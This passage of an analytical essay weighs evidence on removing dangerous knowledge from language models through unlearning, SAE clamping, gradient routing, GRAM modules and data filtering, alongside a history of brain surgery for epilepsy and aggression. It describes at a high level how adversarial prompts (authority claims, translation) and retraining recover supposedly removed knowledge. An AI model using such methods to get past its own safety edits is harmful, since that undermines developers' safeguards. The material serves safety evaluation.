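Prompts that claimed some kind of authority worked best, producing leaks in 82.5% to 90% of responses. Multiple-choice prompts worked worst, at 45% to 70%. The letter test also missed the most knowledge in Shone and Dunlap's models, so a developer who relies on multiple-choice questions is likely to overestimate how much knowledge was removed. The questions that leaked after one unlearning method were often not the ones that leaked after another, so a list of prompts that broke one method is a poor test of the next.

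The leakage rates are less reliable than they look because the judge made errors in both directions. A person who checked ten of the responses without seeing the scores agreed with the judge on only seven. The judge gave 0.739 to a response that said an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, when the right answer was a florist and a game developer. It gave 0.190 to a response that revealed the right answer, so that leak wasn't counted.

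Some right answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of a leak is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, Kuwait City, which a model could guess from his surname. Another response correctly included his Prix Goncourt, which a model would not guess from his name.

The study lacks a leakage rate for a model that never learned about these authors. If that rate were 10%, the hidden share for NPO would be 62.8/77.5, or 81%. If it were 70%, because the judge accepts plausible guesses, the hidden share would be only 2.8/17.5, or 16%. The Prix Goncourt answer and others like it make a 70% rate hard to believe, but the experiment doesn't rule it out. The experiment also covers only two authors and one model, and knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning may be easier or harder to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

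Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages without adding any tricks. Only 2.95% of the responses leaked, and the rate was highest in German, at 10%. This suggests that translation alone is not much of a threat here, but the measured rate may be too low. They detected leaks by counting words shared with a reference answer, which can miss a correct answer in different words or a different script. They warn against comparing the figure directly with the English ones.

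### Removing knowledge through learned features

Most of these methods train the model's weights. A more targeted approach is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the features that represent a dangerous subject, and then turn those features off. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tried this on two small Gemma models with the biology questions in WMDP.

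Setting the features to zero was ineffective, so the researchers had to multiply a feature's activity by a negative number to make the model fail. Doing this to a single biology feature could stop the model from answering some of the questions correctly, with little harm to its performance on other subjects. Changing several features at once covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as RMU's.

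The need for negative values is a reason to doubt that the knowledge was gone. Suppose a feature with direction d has an activation of 3, so it adds 3d to the residual stream. Zeroing the feature removes that contribution. If the model still answers correctly, it must be getting the information from elsewhere, perhaps from other features or from the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Multiplying the feature's activation by −10 instead adds −30d, a large vector in the opposite direction, which can keep the model from using the information without removing it.

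Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, report that clamping, which means fixing a feature at a chosen value, worked better when they applied it only under certain conditions. Their models answered fewer harmful questions and kept their performance on harmless ones. Adding a condition is a sensible way to limit side effects, because the clamp then doesn't affect most prompts. But this helps with claim 4 rather than claim 3. A clamp that acts only in certain contexts resembles the backdoors in Shone and Dunlap's models, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

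### Choosing the location before training

Developers can avoid the search for a location by deciding in advance where a model will store a subject. In ordinary training, every piece of text can change every weight. Gradient routing restricts this. The gradient tells the training process which way to change each weight, and for each piece of text the method multiplies it by a mask:

change in weight = −η × mask × gradient

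Here η sets the size of the step. A mask of 1 lets the text update the weight, and a mask of 0 prevents it. If the text is about virology, the mask is 1 for the weights set aside for virology and 0 for the rest. Deleting those weights later should remove the model's knowledge of virology. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the idea, usually assigned masks by broad labels, such as text to forget and text to keep.

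*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a variant called selective gradient masking. The earlier version masked gradients as they passed through the activations of some layers. The variant masks the weight gradients instead and can do so in every layer, which keeps more of the unwanted knowledge from spreading.

The experiment removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia and compared masking with two kinds of data filtering, which leaves text out of the training data. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, while the strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. For the same loss of other knowledge, masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did.

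Masking also worked better than filtering when some labels were wrong, which matters because nobody can label billions of documents without mistakes. When a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it like any other text. One possible explanation is that, with masking, the weights set aside for biology already predict such an article well, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. Restoring the removed biology took seven times as much retraining after masking as after an ordinary unlearning method, but someone with enough data and computing power could still do it.

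### Modules that a developer can delete

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea with Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). Each layer has a large core MLP for general knowledge and a small module for each dangerous subject. On virology text, the model can use the knowledge stored in the core, but training updates only the virology module. The text's label determines which module is updated, so the model doesn't have to learn where to send each token.

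Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes tests the company ran with the research firm AE Studio. Using a method called GRAM, the researchers trained one model on a mix of web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as never training on it, without hurting general performance. When the researchers tried to restore a subject with a small amount of training, GRAM resisted about as well as data filtering, while unlearning applied after training was easy to reverse.

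GRAM performed as well as filtering in repeats of the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The difference between having a module on and off grew with model size. GRAM also needs fewer training runs when a developer wants several versions of a model. With four modules that can each be on or off, one run gives 16 configurations, including one that a vetted virology laboratory could use. Filtering would need a separate run for each configuration.

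These results are more encouraging than any from unlearning, but they are preliminary. Anthropic measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do harmful tasks, and it has not used GRAM in any Claude model. Developers also have to decide which subjects are dangerous and provide labels before training begins. And some dangerous abilities may be so mixed up with general knowledge that neither modules nor filtering can separate them.

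I think GRAM's success is consistent with the evidence that knowing where a model stores a fact is little help in removing it. Finding one place where a finished model stores a fact doesn't rule out that other parts store it too. Deleting GRAM's module works because training prevented the other parts from learning from the labeled text, which no search of a finished model can do.

### What filtering costs

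Data filtering is the simplest of these approaches, since a model can't store information that was never in its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested it on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using a training set of 550 billion tokens before filtering. The strong filter, which used a list of blocked terms, removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from the final phase. Some of those documents must have been harmless.

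The model that best resisted attempts to restore the knowledge combined this filter with two kinds of safety training applied afterward, so filtering and suppression can work together.

Training data has to be filtered before the most expensive part of a model's development, so a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model can only filter the data for the next one. Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. If a user pastes in a paper on virology, a capable model may be able to reason about it without having learned any virology in training.

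### When suppression is enough

Not every developer needs claim 3. People who can only send a model prompts over the internet can't retrain it or reset its neurons, so a recovery test that does those things simulates an attack they can't carry out. An edit that reliably blocks dangerous answers protects the public from such users even if the knowledge is still in the weights. 新智元 makes this point about the models in Anthropic's study, comparing the block to a gate in front of a warehouse that is still full.

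This is a good argument, but it holds only if the suppression withstands prompts. The four methods that Gupta and colleagues attacked apparently did not, even though the testers never changed the weights. Developers of commercial models also use refusal training and separate classifiers that screen prompts and answers, but a determined attacker can sometimes get past those too. Suppression can be a useful extra layer if someone has tested it against more than the standard questions.

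The developer also has to be sure that access will stay limited. Customers who buy fine-tuning access can retrain the model, and someone who steals the weights can do anything to it that a researcher can. Even a later update by the developer might accidentally restore the knowledge. A recovery test run before any of these changes may no longer reflect the risk.

Suppressing a capability offers little protection when a model's weights are public. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from real forgetting. The usual benchmarks, including TOFU and WMDP, use fixed questions. They don't test a model against an attacker who has the weights, knows which unlearning method the developer used and adapts to it. Anyone who downloads the model can become that attacker, so the developer should have skilled testers try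 such attacks before release.

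## Clinical evidence: how brain surgery has acted on localization

Neurosurgeons sometimes destroy brain tissue to stop a harmful condition. Like engineers planning a safety edit, they have to decide when evidence about location justifies a permanent change, but they can't test the operation on a copy of the patient first. Surgery for epilepsy and surgery for aggression both relied on recordings, stimulation and lesions. Epilepsy surgery became a standard treatment, while surgery for aggression nearly disappeared.

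### Choosing what to remove in epilepsy

An epileptic seizure is a burst of abnormal activity in which large numbers of neurons fire together. In many patients the seizures start in one part of the brain, and if drugs don't control them, a surgeon may remove that part. The target is the epileptogenic zone, the smallest area whose removal would stop the seizures. In a 2001 review, Felix Rosenow and Hans Lüders explained that no test shows this zone directly. Doctors infer it from several kinds of evidence, each of which locates something slightly different:

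| Evidence | What it locates | Why it can miss the zone |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's behavior during a seizure | Tissue that produces the symptoms | The seizure may have started elsewhere and spread |
| Recordings between seizures | Tissue that produces abnormal spikes | This tissue often extends beyond the zone |
| Recordings during a seizure | Where the seizure first appears | It may have started where there was no electrode |
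| Brain scans | Visible damage | The damage may be harmless, or only part of the zone |
| Memory and language tests | Tissue that works poorly | Poor function can extend beyond the zone |

Electrical stimulation can add to this evidence. If stimulating a site brings on the strange smell or rising feeling that a patient's seizures usually begin with, that site is more likely to be involved in the seizures.

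Stimulation can also show surgeons which tissue to spare. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* (Alexandratou, Sefcikova and colleagues, 2025) describes how a surgeon uses a current to briefly disable about 5 square millimeters of cortex while the patient performs a task. If the patient falters, the site matters to that task. The team collected 4,325 sites where stimulation changed behavior, from 954 patients. Most of the patients had slow-growing tumors, which may have shifted some functions to other parts of the brain, and surgeons had tested only the sites that mattered for each operation.

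Doctors can confirm which brain tissue is causing a patient's epileptic seizures only by operating. If a surgeon removes 30 cubic centimeters of tissue and the seizures stop, that tissue probably contained the zone that caused them, but removing 10 might have been enough. If the seizures continue, the surgeon may have missed the zone, left part of it behind, or removed only one of two regions that can each start a seizure.

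### A randomized trial of epilepsy surgery

Until 2001, support for epilepsy surgery came from case series, in which doctors report how their own patients fared. *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Surgery for Temporal-Lobe Epilepsy* (Wiebe, Blume and colleagues, 2001) randomly assigned 40 patients to surgery and 40 to a year of drug treatment. The patients had seizures about once a month or more despite having tried at least two drugs. Patients at the Canadian hospital where the trial took place normally waited a year for surgery, so joining the trial did not delay anyone's operation.

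Surgeons operated only if the recordings, scans and memory tests agreed. They turned away two patients because the results conflicted. A third patient had no seizures while in the hospital for recording, and a fourth declined the operation. The other 36 had a largely standard operation that removed the amygdala, the front part of the hippocampus and several centimeters of the front of one temporal lobe.

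After a year, 58% of the surgery group were free of seizures that impair awareness, compared with 8% of the drug group. The patients knew which treatment they had received, but outside specialists reviewed their seizure diaries without knowing who had written them. A 2017 trial in India found a similar difference in children, with 77% free of seizures after surgery and 7% without it.

The localization behind these results was fairly coarse. In the Canadian trial, doctors had to identify the correct side and lobe, and surgeons then removed enough tissue to allow for some error. Of the 36 patients who had the operation, 13 still had seizures that impaired their awareness, even though their tests had agreed.

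Wiebe and colleagues considered one year a reasonable guide to the longer term. A British team led by Jane de Tisi later followed 615 adults after several kinds of epilepsy surgery. They estimated that 52% remained free of seizures that impaired awareness for five years, and 47% for ten. Some relapses probably came from tissue that was already causing seizures and that the surgeon had left behind, and others may have come from tissue that began to cause seizures only later.

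### The operation on HM

Henry Molaison, the patient known as HM, could no longer form lasting memories after the surgeon William Scoville operated on both his temporal lobes in 1953. Molaison was 27, and his seizures had left him unable to work. Recordings had not shown where the seizures started, and Scoville later described the operation as "frankly experimental." He had performed similar operations on people with severe psychosis, in whom memory loss was easy to miss.

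Molaison had far fewer seizures afterward, though he still needed seizure drugs. His memory had not recovered when he died in 2008. Scoville estimated that the damage reached 8 centimeters back from the tip of each temporal lobe, but scans published in 1997 showed that it reached only about 5.

Removing one hippocampus can do the same harm as removing both if the other is already damaged. Wilder Penfield and Brenda Milner described a patient, P.B., who developed severe memory loss after surgery on his left temporal lobe alone. When he died years later, an autopsy found old damage to his right hippocampus, so the surgeon had probably removed his only working one.

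Science News' *Surgery for epilepsy outshines medication* explains that before operating, doctors now check whether the opposite side of the brain is compensating for the damaged one. In the Canadian trial, patients with signs of poor memory on the healthy side received a barbiturate through an artery to the brain. The drug silences one hemisphere for a few minutes, so doctors can test whether the other can form memories alone. Patients did not have surgery if their memory depended on the side the surgeon planned to remove.

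These checks did not prevent all harm. Two of the 36 patients had a decline in verbal memory that interfered with their jobs. Another 22 lost part of their upper field of vision, which the surgeons had expected and the patients did not notice.

### The case for operating on aggression

In the late 1930s, Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy removed both temporal lobes from rhesus monkeys, and the animals became tame. They also put inedible objects in their mouths and seemed unable to recognize things by sight. Later researchers traced the tameness mainly to the loss of the amygdala. Around the same time as the monkey experiments, Walter Hess found that stimulating a cat's hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, could make the cat hiss and attack.

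Other experiments did not fit. In 1948, Philip Bard and Vernon Mountcastle reported that cats became ferocious after losing the amygdala. In 1954, Rosvold, Mirsky and Pribram removed it from three high-ranking monkeys in the same group, one after another. Two of them fell in rank, but the third stayed dominant, perhaps because the monkeys just below him were submissive.

Surgeons nevertheless began to operate on people. In Japan, Hirotaro Narabayashi destroyed part of the amygdala, and from 1962 Keiji Sano destroyed part of the hypothalamus. Sano chose the exact spot by finding where stimulation raised blood pressure, quickened the pulse and widened the pupils. Those responses are evidence that the spot affects bodily arousal, but they don't establish that it causes a patient's violence.

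In the United States, Vernon Mark and Frank Ervin argued in *Violence and the Brain* (1970) that some repeated violence comes from disease in the limbic system, which includes the amygdala, and that doctors should look for it and treat it. Their best-known patient, Julia, had epilepsy and had stabbed a woman. Electrodes in her temporal lobe picked up abnormal activity. When her doctors stimulated the area while she played the guitar, she flung it away and attacked the wall. Mark and Ervin destroyed tissue there and reported that her rages almost stopped afterward.

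Recording, stimulation and a lesion all pointed to the same area in Julia, which is fairly good evidence that abnormal activity there contributed to her attacks. But she had epilepsy, and most violent people don't. In a 1967 letter with the neurosurgeon William Sweet, Mark and Ervin had suggested that brain disease might help explain why some people became violent during urban riots. A case like Julia's gives almost no support to that idea.

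### Success rates without a comparison

Narabayashi reported improvement in about 85% of his patients. Sano reported good results in 95% of his patients at first, and in 78% of those he could follow for more than ten years. A 2008 review of amygdala operations found reported improvement rates between 33% and 100%.

Such figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group. Suppose a patient has between 2 and 10 outbursts a month, with an average of 6, and the family agrees to surgery after a month with 10. The next month will probably have about 6, so even a useless operation would seem to reduce outbursts by 40%. Something similar may have happened in the epilepsy trial, where the typical patient in the drug group had 34% fewer seizures than before. Without that group, we would not know that surgery did better.

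The surgeons also tended to judge the results themselves, and a patient who had become sluggish could count as improved. Sano called his approach "sedative neurosurgery." Mark and Ervin wrote that another patient, an engineer they called Thomas, had gone four years without a rage. The psychiatrist Peter Breggin investigated and reported that Thomas was delusional, unable to work and repeatedly hospitalized. Thomas's family sued, and a jury found for the doctors in 1979. Both accounts could be true, since freedom from rage is only one measure of how a patient is doing.

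An intervention can also reduce aggression by disrupting something else. Lewis, Calipari and Siciliano (2021), in *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior*, describe an experiment in which one of them activated certain cells in the hippocampus of mice, and the mice attacked intruders less. This suggested that the cells inhibit aggression. But a marker of recent neural activity appeared across the hippocampus, as it does after a seizure, and videos confirmed that some of the mice had had mild seizures, which had probably interrupted the attacks.

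### The critics and the National Commission

The psychologist Elliot Valenstein, one of the main scientific critics, questioned the stimulation evidence. He and his colleagues had found rats that drank whenever a current reached the hypothalamus. When the researchers took the water away and kept stimulating through the same electrode with the same current, many of the rats began to eat or gnaw instead. So a surgeon who sees stimulation cause an attack can't assume that the site is specific to attacking.

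Other critics feared that governments would use surgery to control prisoners and protesters. In 1973, a Michigan court considered a plan to compare amygdala surgery with a hormone-suppressing drug in men held in state hospitals. It ruled that someone held involuntarily could not give valid consent to such a dangerous and experimental operation.

In 1977, the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects declined to recommend a ban on psychosurgery. It had commissioned two studies of former patients. More than half the patients in each study had improved, with few signs of lasting harm to their mental abilities. The Commission wanted independent review of each operation, careful checks on consent and further research, and it opposed any use of surgery for social control.

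Its findings were more favorable than many people had expected, but they only weakly support the operations on violent patients. Most of the people in the two studies had surgery on the frontal lobes or their connections, for conditions such as depression and chronic pain. The studies were also too small, and the operations too varied, to show which patients would benefit.

Surgeons now rarely destroy tissue to treat aggression. A few centers use deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which an implanted electrode delivers pulses continuously, often in the same part of the hypothalamus that Sano targeted. Doctors can adjust the current or switch it off, so choosing the wrong site does less harm. In 2013, Angelo Franzini and colleagues reported improvement in six of seven patients, but their series had no control group and so has the same weakness as the older ones.

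### Agreement between methods

Researchers looking for new treatment targets now often rely on convergence, trusting a target more when different methods point to it. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues, 2023) recommends checking lesion and imaging findings against each other. If the two disagree, researchers need to reconsider the data.

*Using causal methods to map symptoms to brain circuits in neurodevelopment disorders* (Cohen, 2022) proposes a sequence of tests. Researchers would first study brain injuries to find a circuit for one symptom, then look for changes in that circuit in patients who have the symptom without an injury. Next they would test whether stimulation through the skull can alter the circuit, and finally they would run clinical trials.

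*Brain stimulation and brain lesions converge on common causal circuits* (Siddiqi, Schaper and colleagues) used 14 datasets covering 713 patients to compare brain injuries associated with depression, sites where magnetic stimulation had been used to treat it, and sites of implanted DBS electrodes. All three kinds of sites were connected to similar circuits. The strength of a stimulation site's connection to the circuit predicted how well stimulation worked in patients whose data the team had not used to find the circuit. A separate analysis of movement symptoms in Parkinson's disease identified a different circuit.

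In another study, researchers mapped eleven brain injuries that had happened to relieve patients' tremor. The injuries were in different places, but all were connected to one small part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Surgeons were already treating tremor there, because decades earlier a patient's tremor had improved after an operation accidentally damaged the thalamus.

In treating tremor, a surgeon can also test a site immediately before destroying it. With focused ultrasound, the surgeon first warms the tissue just enough to disable it temporarily. If the tremor stops and no serious side effects appear, the surgeon applies more energy to make a permanent lesion. In a large randomized trial, about a third of patients had abnormal sensations afterward and about a third had poor coordination. These problems persisted after a year in 9% and 14% of patients, so even testing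 the exact site did not predict every lasting effect.

### How lesion network mapping works

The depression and tremor studies both used lesion network mapping, which researchers introduced in 2015 to explain why injuries in different places can cause the same symptom. It has three steps:

1. Researchers mark each patient's injury on a standard map of the brain.
2. Using scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest, they calculate how closely activity at that location rises and falls with activity everywhere else.
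3. They combine the results for all the patients and look for regions connected to most of the injuries.

The scans come from healthy people because researchers rarely have suitable scans of the patients themselves. In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argued that this creates a basic problem. If each patient has one small injury, the value of the map at region r is

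map(r) = average over patients of C(injury, r)

where C is the connectivity measured in the healthy people. Every study uses much the same C, and the patients determine only which parts of it the researchers average.

Suppose a hub, a region connected to much of the brain, has connectivities of 0.6 and 0.5 with two places where injury causes one symptom, and 0.7 and 0.6 with two places where injury causes another. The averages are 0.55 and 0.65, so the hub stands out on the maps for both symptoms even though they are unrelated.

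The team found this pattern in published work. Maps for addiction, migraine, schizophrenia and vertigo highlighted much the same regions, and injuries placed at random often produced similar maps. With 20 to 25 scattered injuries, a typical number, the map already had a correlation above 0.62 with a map of how connected each region is overall. The team had the locations needed to compare 78 published maps with maps of random injuries, and 70 showed no reliable difference.

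These results also weaken some evidence for convergence. If researchers map injuries and stimulation sites using the same scans of healthy people, part of the agreement between the maps may come from the scans. Shared scans are a weaker explanation for the depression circuit's predictions for new patients. But a map could predict who improves without being specific to depression.

### Replies to the criticism

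*‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users of the method, reanalyzed their data and concluded that it does find differences between conditions. They say their studies include tests of whether a map is specific to a symptom, which the critics left out. Fox concedes that his group had never published a clear guide to these tests. Martijn van den Heuvel doubts that more testing can solve a problem built into the calculation. František Váša, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the critique, thinks both sides are partly right. He also points to a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict patients' deficits after a stroke.

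Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each set of injuries to random places 10,000 times, keeping the injuries' sizes, shapes and amount of overlap. A region counted only if the real injuries were connected to it more consistently than the random ones were. The visual cortex met this standard for vision loss, and areas including the hippocampus met it for amnesia. No region met it for migraine.

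The results for vision and amnesia are reassuring, but researchers already knew roughly which regions those maps should show. The migraine data covered only 11 injuries, so the analysis could have missed a real network. The critics have a strong case against trusting a map that nobody has compared with random injuries, but a weaker case against the whole method, because some maps passed such comparisons.

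Even an accurate lesion network map doesn't determine how to treat a patient. Hirabayashi (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, points out that lesion network mapping relies on correlations, so it can't show which parts of a network cause the symptom or whether a treatment should excite or inhibit them. Hirabayashi proposes investigating both questions in animals before treating patients. Joutsa and colleagues add that the best target may be a circuit that could compensate for the damage, which a map of the injuries would not necessarily reveal.

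### Knowing whether a treatment works without knowing why

Lewis and colleagues argue that, for researchers who want to treat patients, knowing whether an intervention works may matter more than knowing why. They imagine an intervention that makes rats press a lever for cocaine less often. It might affect the rats' attention, their motivation or how their bodies process the drug. If it also reduced cocaine use in people, the most important question would be whether the benefit outweighed the harm.

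Fox defends lesion network mapping similarly. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* quotes him saying that the most important test of a brain map is whether it can help patients. At least seven clinical trials rely on such maps.

*Symptom-specific brain circuit stimulation* reports a recent trial that assigned 40 patients with both depression and anxiety to magnetic stimulation at either the standard site or a new one intended to treat anxiety. Researchers analyzed results for 36 patients, dividing each patient's improvement in depression by their improvement in anxiety. The typical ratio was 1.08 for the standard site and 0.70 for the new one, mainly because anxiety improved more with the new site. Both groups received real stimulation, so hope of improvement is unlikely to explain the difference.

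But the patients whose targeted circuits changed most did not improve most, according to Harvard Gazette's *A promising first for researchers probing mental illness* (2026). The trial is therefore some evidence that the choice of site matters, but not that the treatment works by changing the circuit's connections as intended. With so few patients, the researchers could have missed a modest relationship between circuit change and improvement. In a summary by the Brain and Behavior Research Foundation, Siddiqi limits the main clinical conclusion to people with both significant anxiety and significant depression.

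Two other results show why a plausible way of choosing a stimulation site needs its own trial. *Proximity to an SGC-DLPFC individualized functional target and outcomes* (Gregory, Siddiqi and colleagues, 2025) looked back at patients who had received stimulation at a standard location. Patients did no better when that location happened to be closer to their personal target, calculated from their own brain scan. *Accelerated TMS Guided by Individualized fMRI Connectivity Targeting Outperformed Conventional Targeting* (Brain and Behavior Research Foundation, 2026) then reported a trial in which choosing the site from each patient's scan worked better than choosing it by measuring the scalp.

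These findings may be compatible. Most personal targets in the first study were within 2 centimeters of the standard location, so a scan might help mainly by preventing larger errors. Mass General Brigham's *Personalized brain imaging improves outcomes for treatment resistant depression* discloses that three of the second trial's researchers are co-inventors on a patent application related to its methods, so an independent trial would be useful.

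The argument that doctors need to know whether an operation works, not why, is persuasive when someone has run a controlled trial. The epilepsy trial measured the operation's total effect, including any compensation by the rest of the brain, so doctors could use the result without a complete theory of seizures. Surgeons who operated to treat aggression couldn't rely on this argument because they lacked good evidence that their operations worked.

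A trial can still miss a rare harm. Wiebe and colleagues expected 2% to 5% of patients to become weak on one side of the body after surgery, but none did. If the true rate were 3%, a group of 36 patients would have no such cases about a third of the time. A trial can also miss a common harm that nobody measures. Counting HM's seizures, for example, would not have revealed his amnesia. Knowing what else a brain area does helps doctors decide what to measure.

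The argument is also weaker for edited models because some users will try to defeat the edit, whereas nobody is trying to bring back a patient's seizures after epilepsy surgery.
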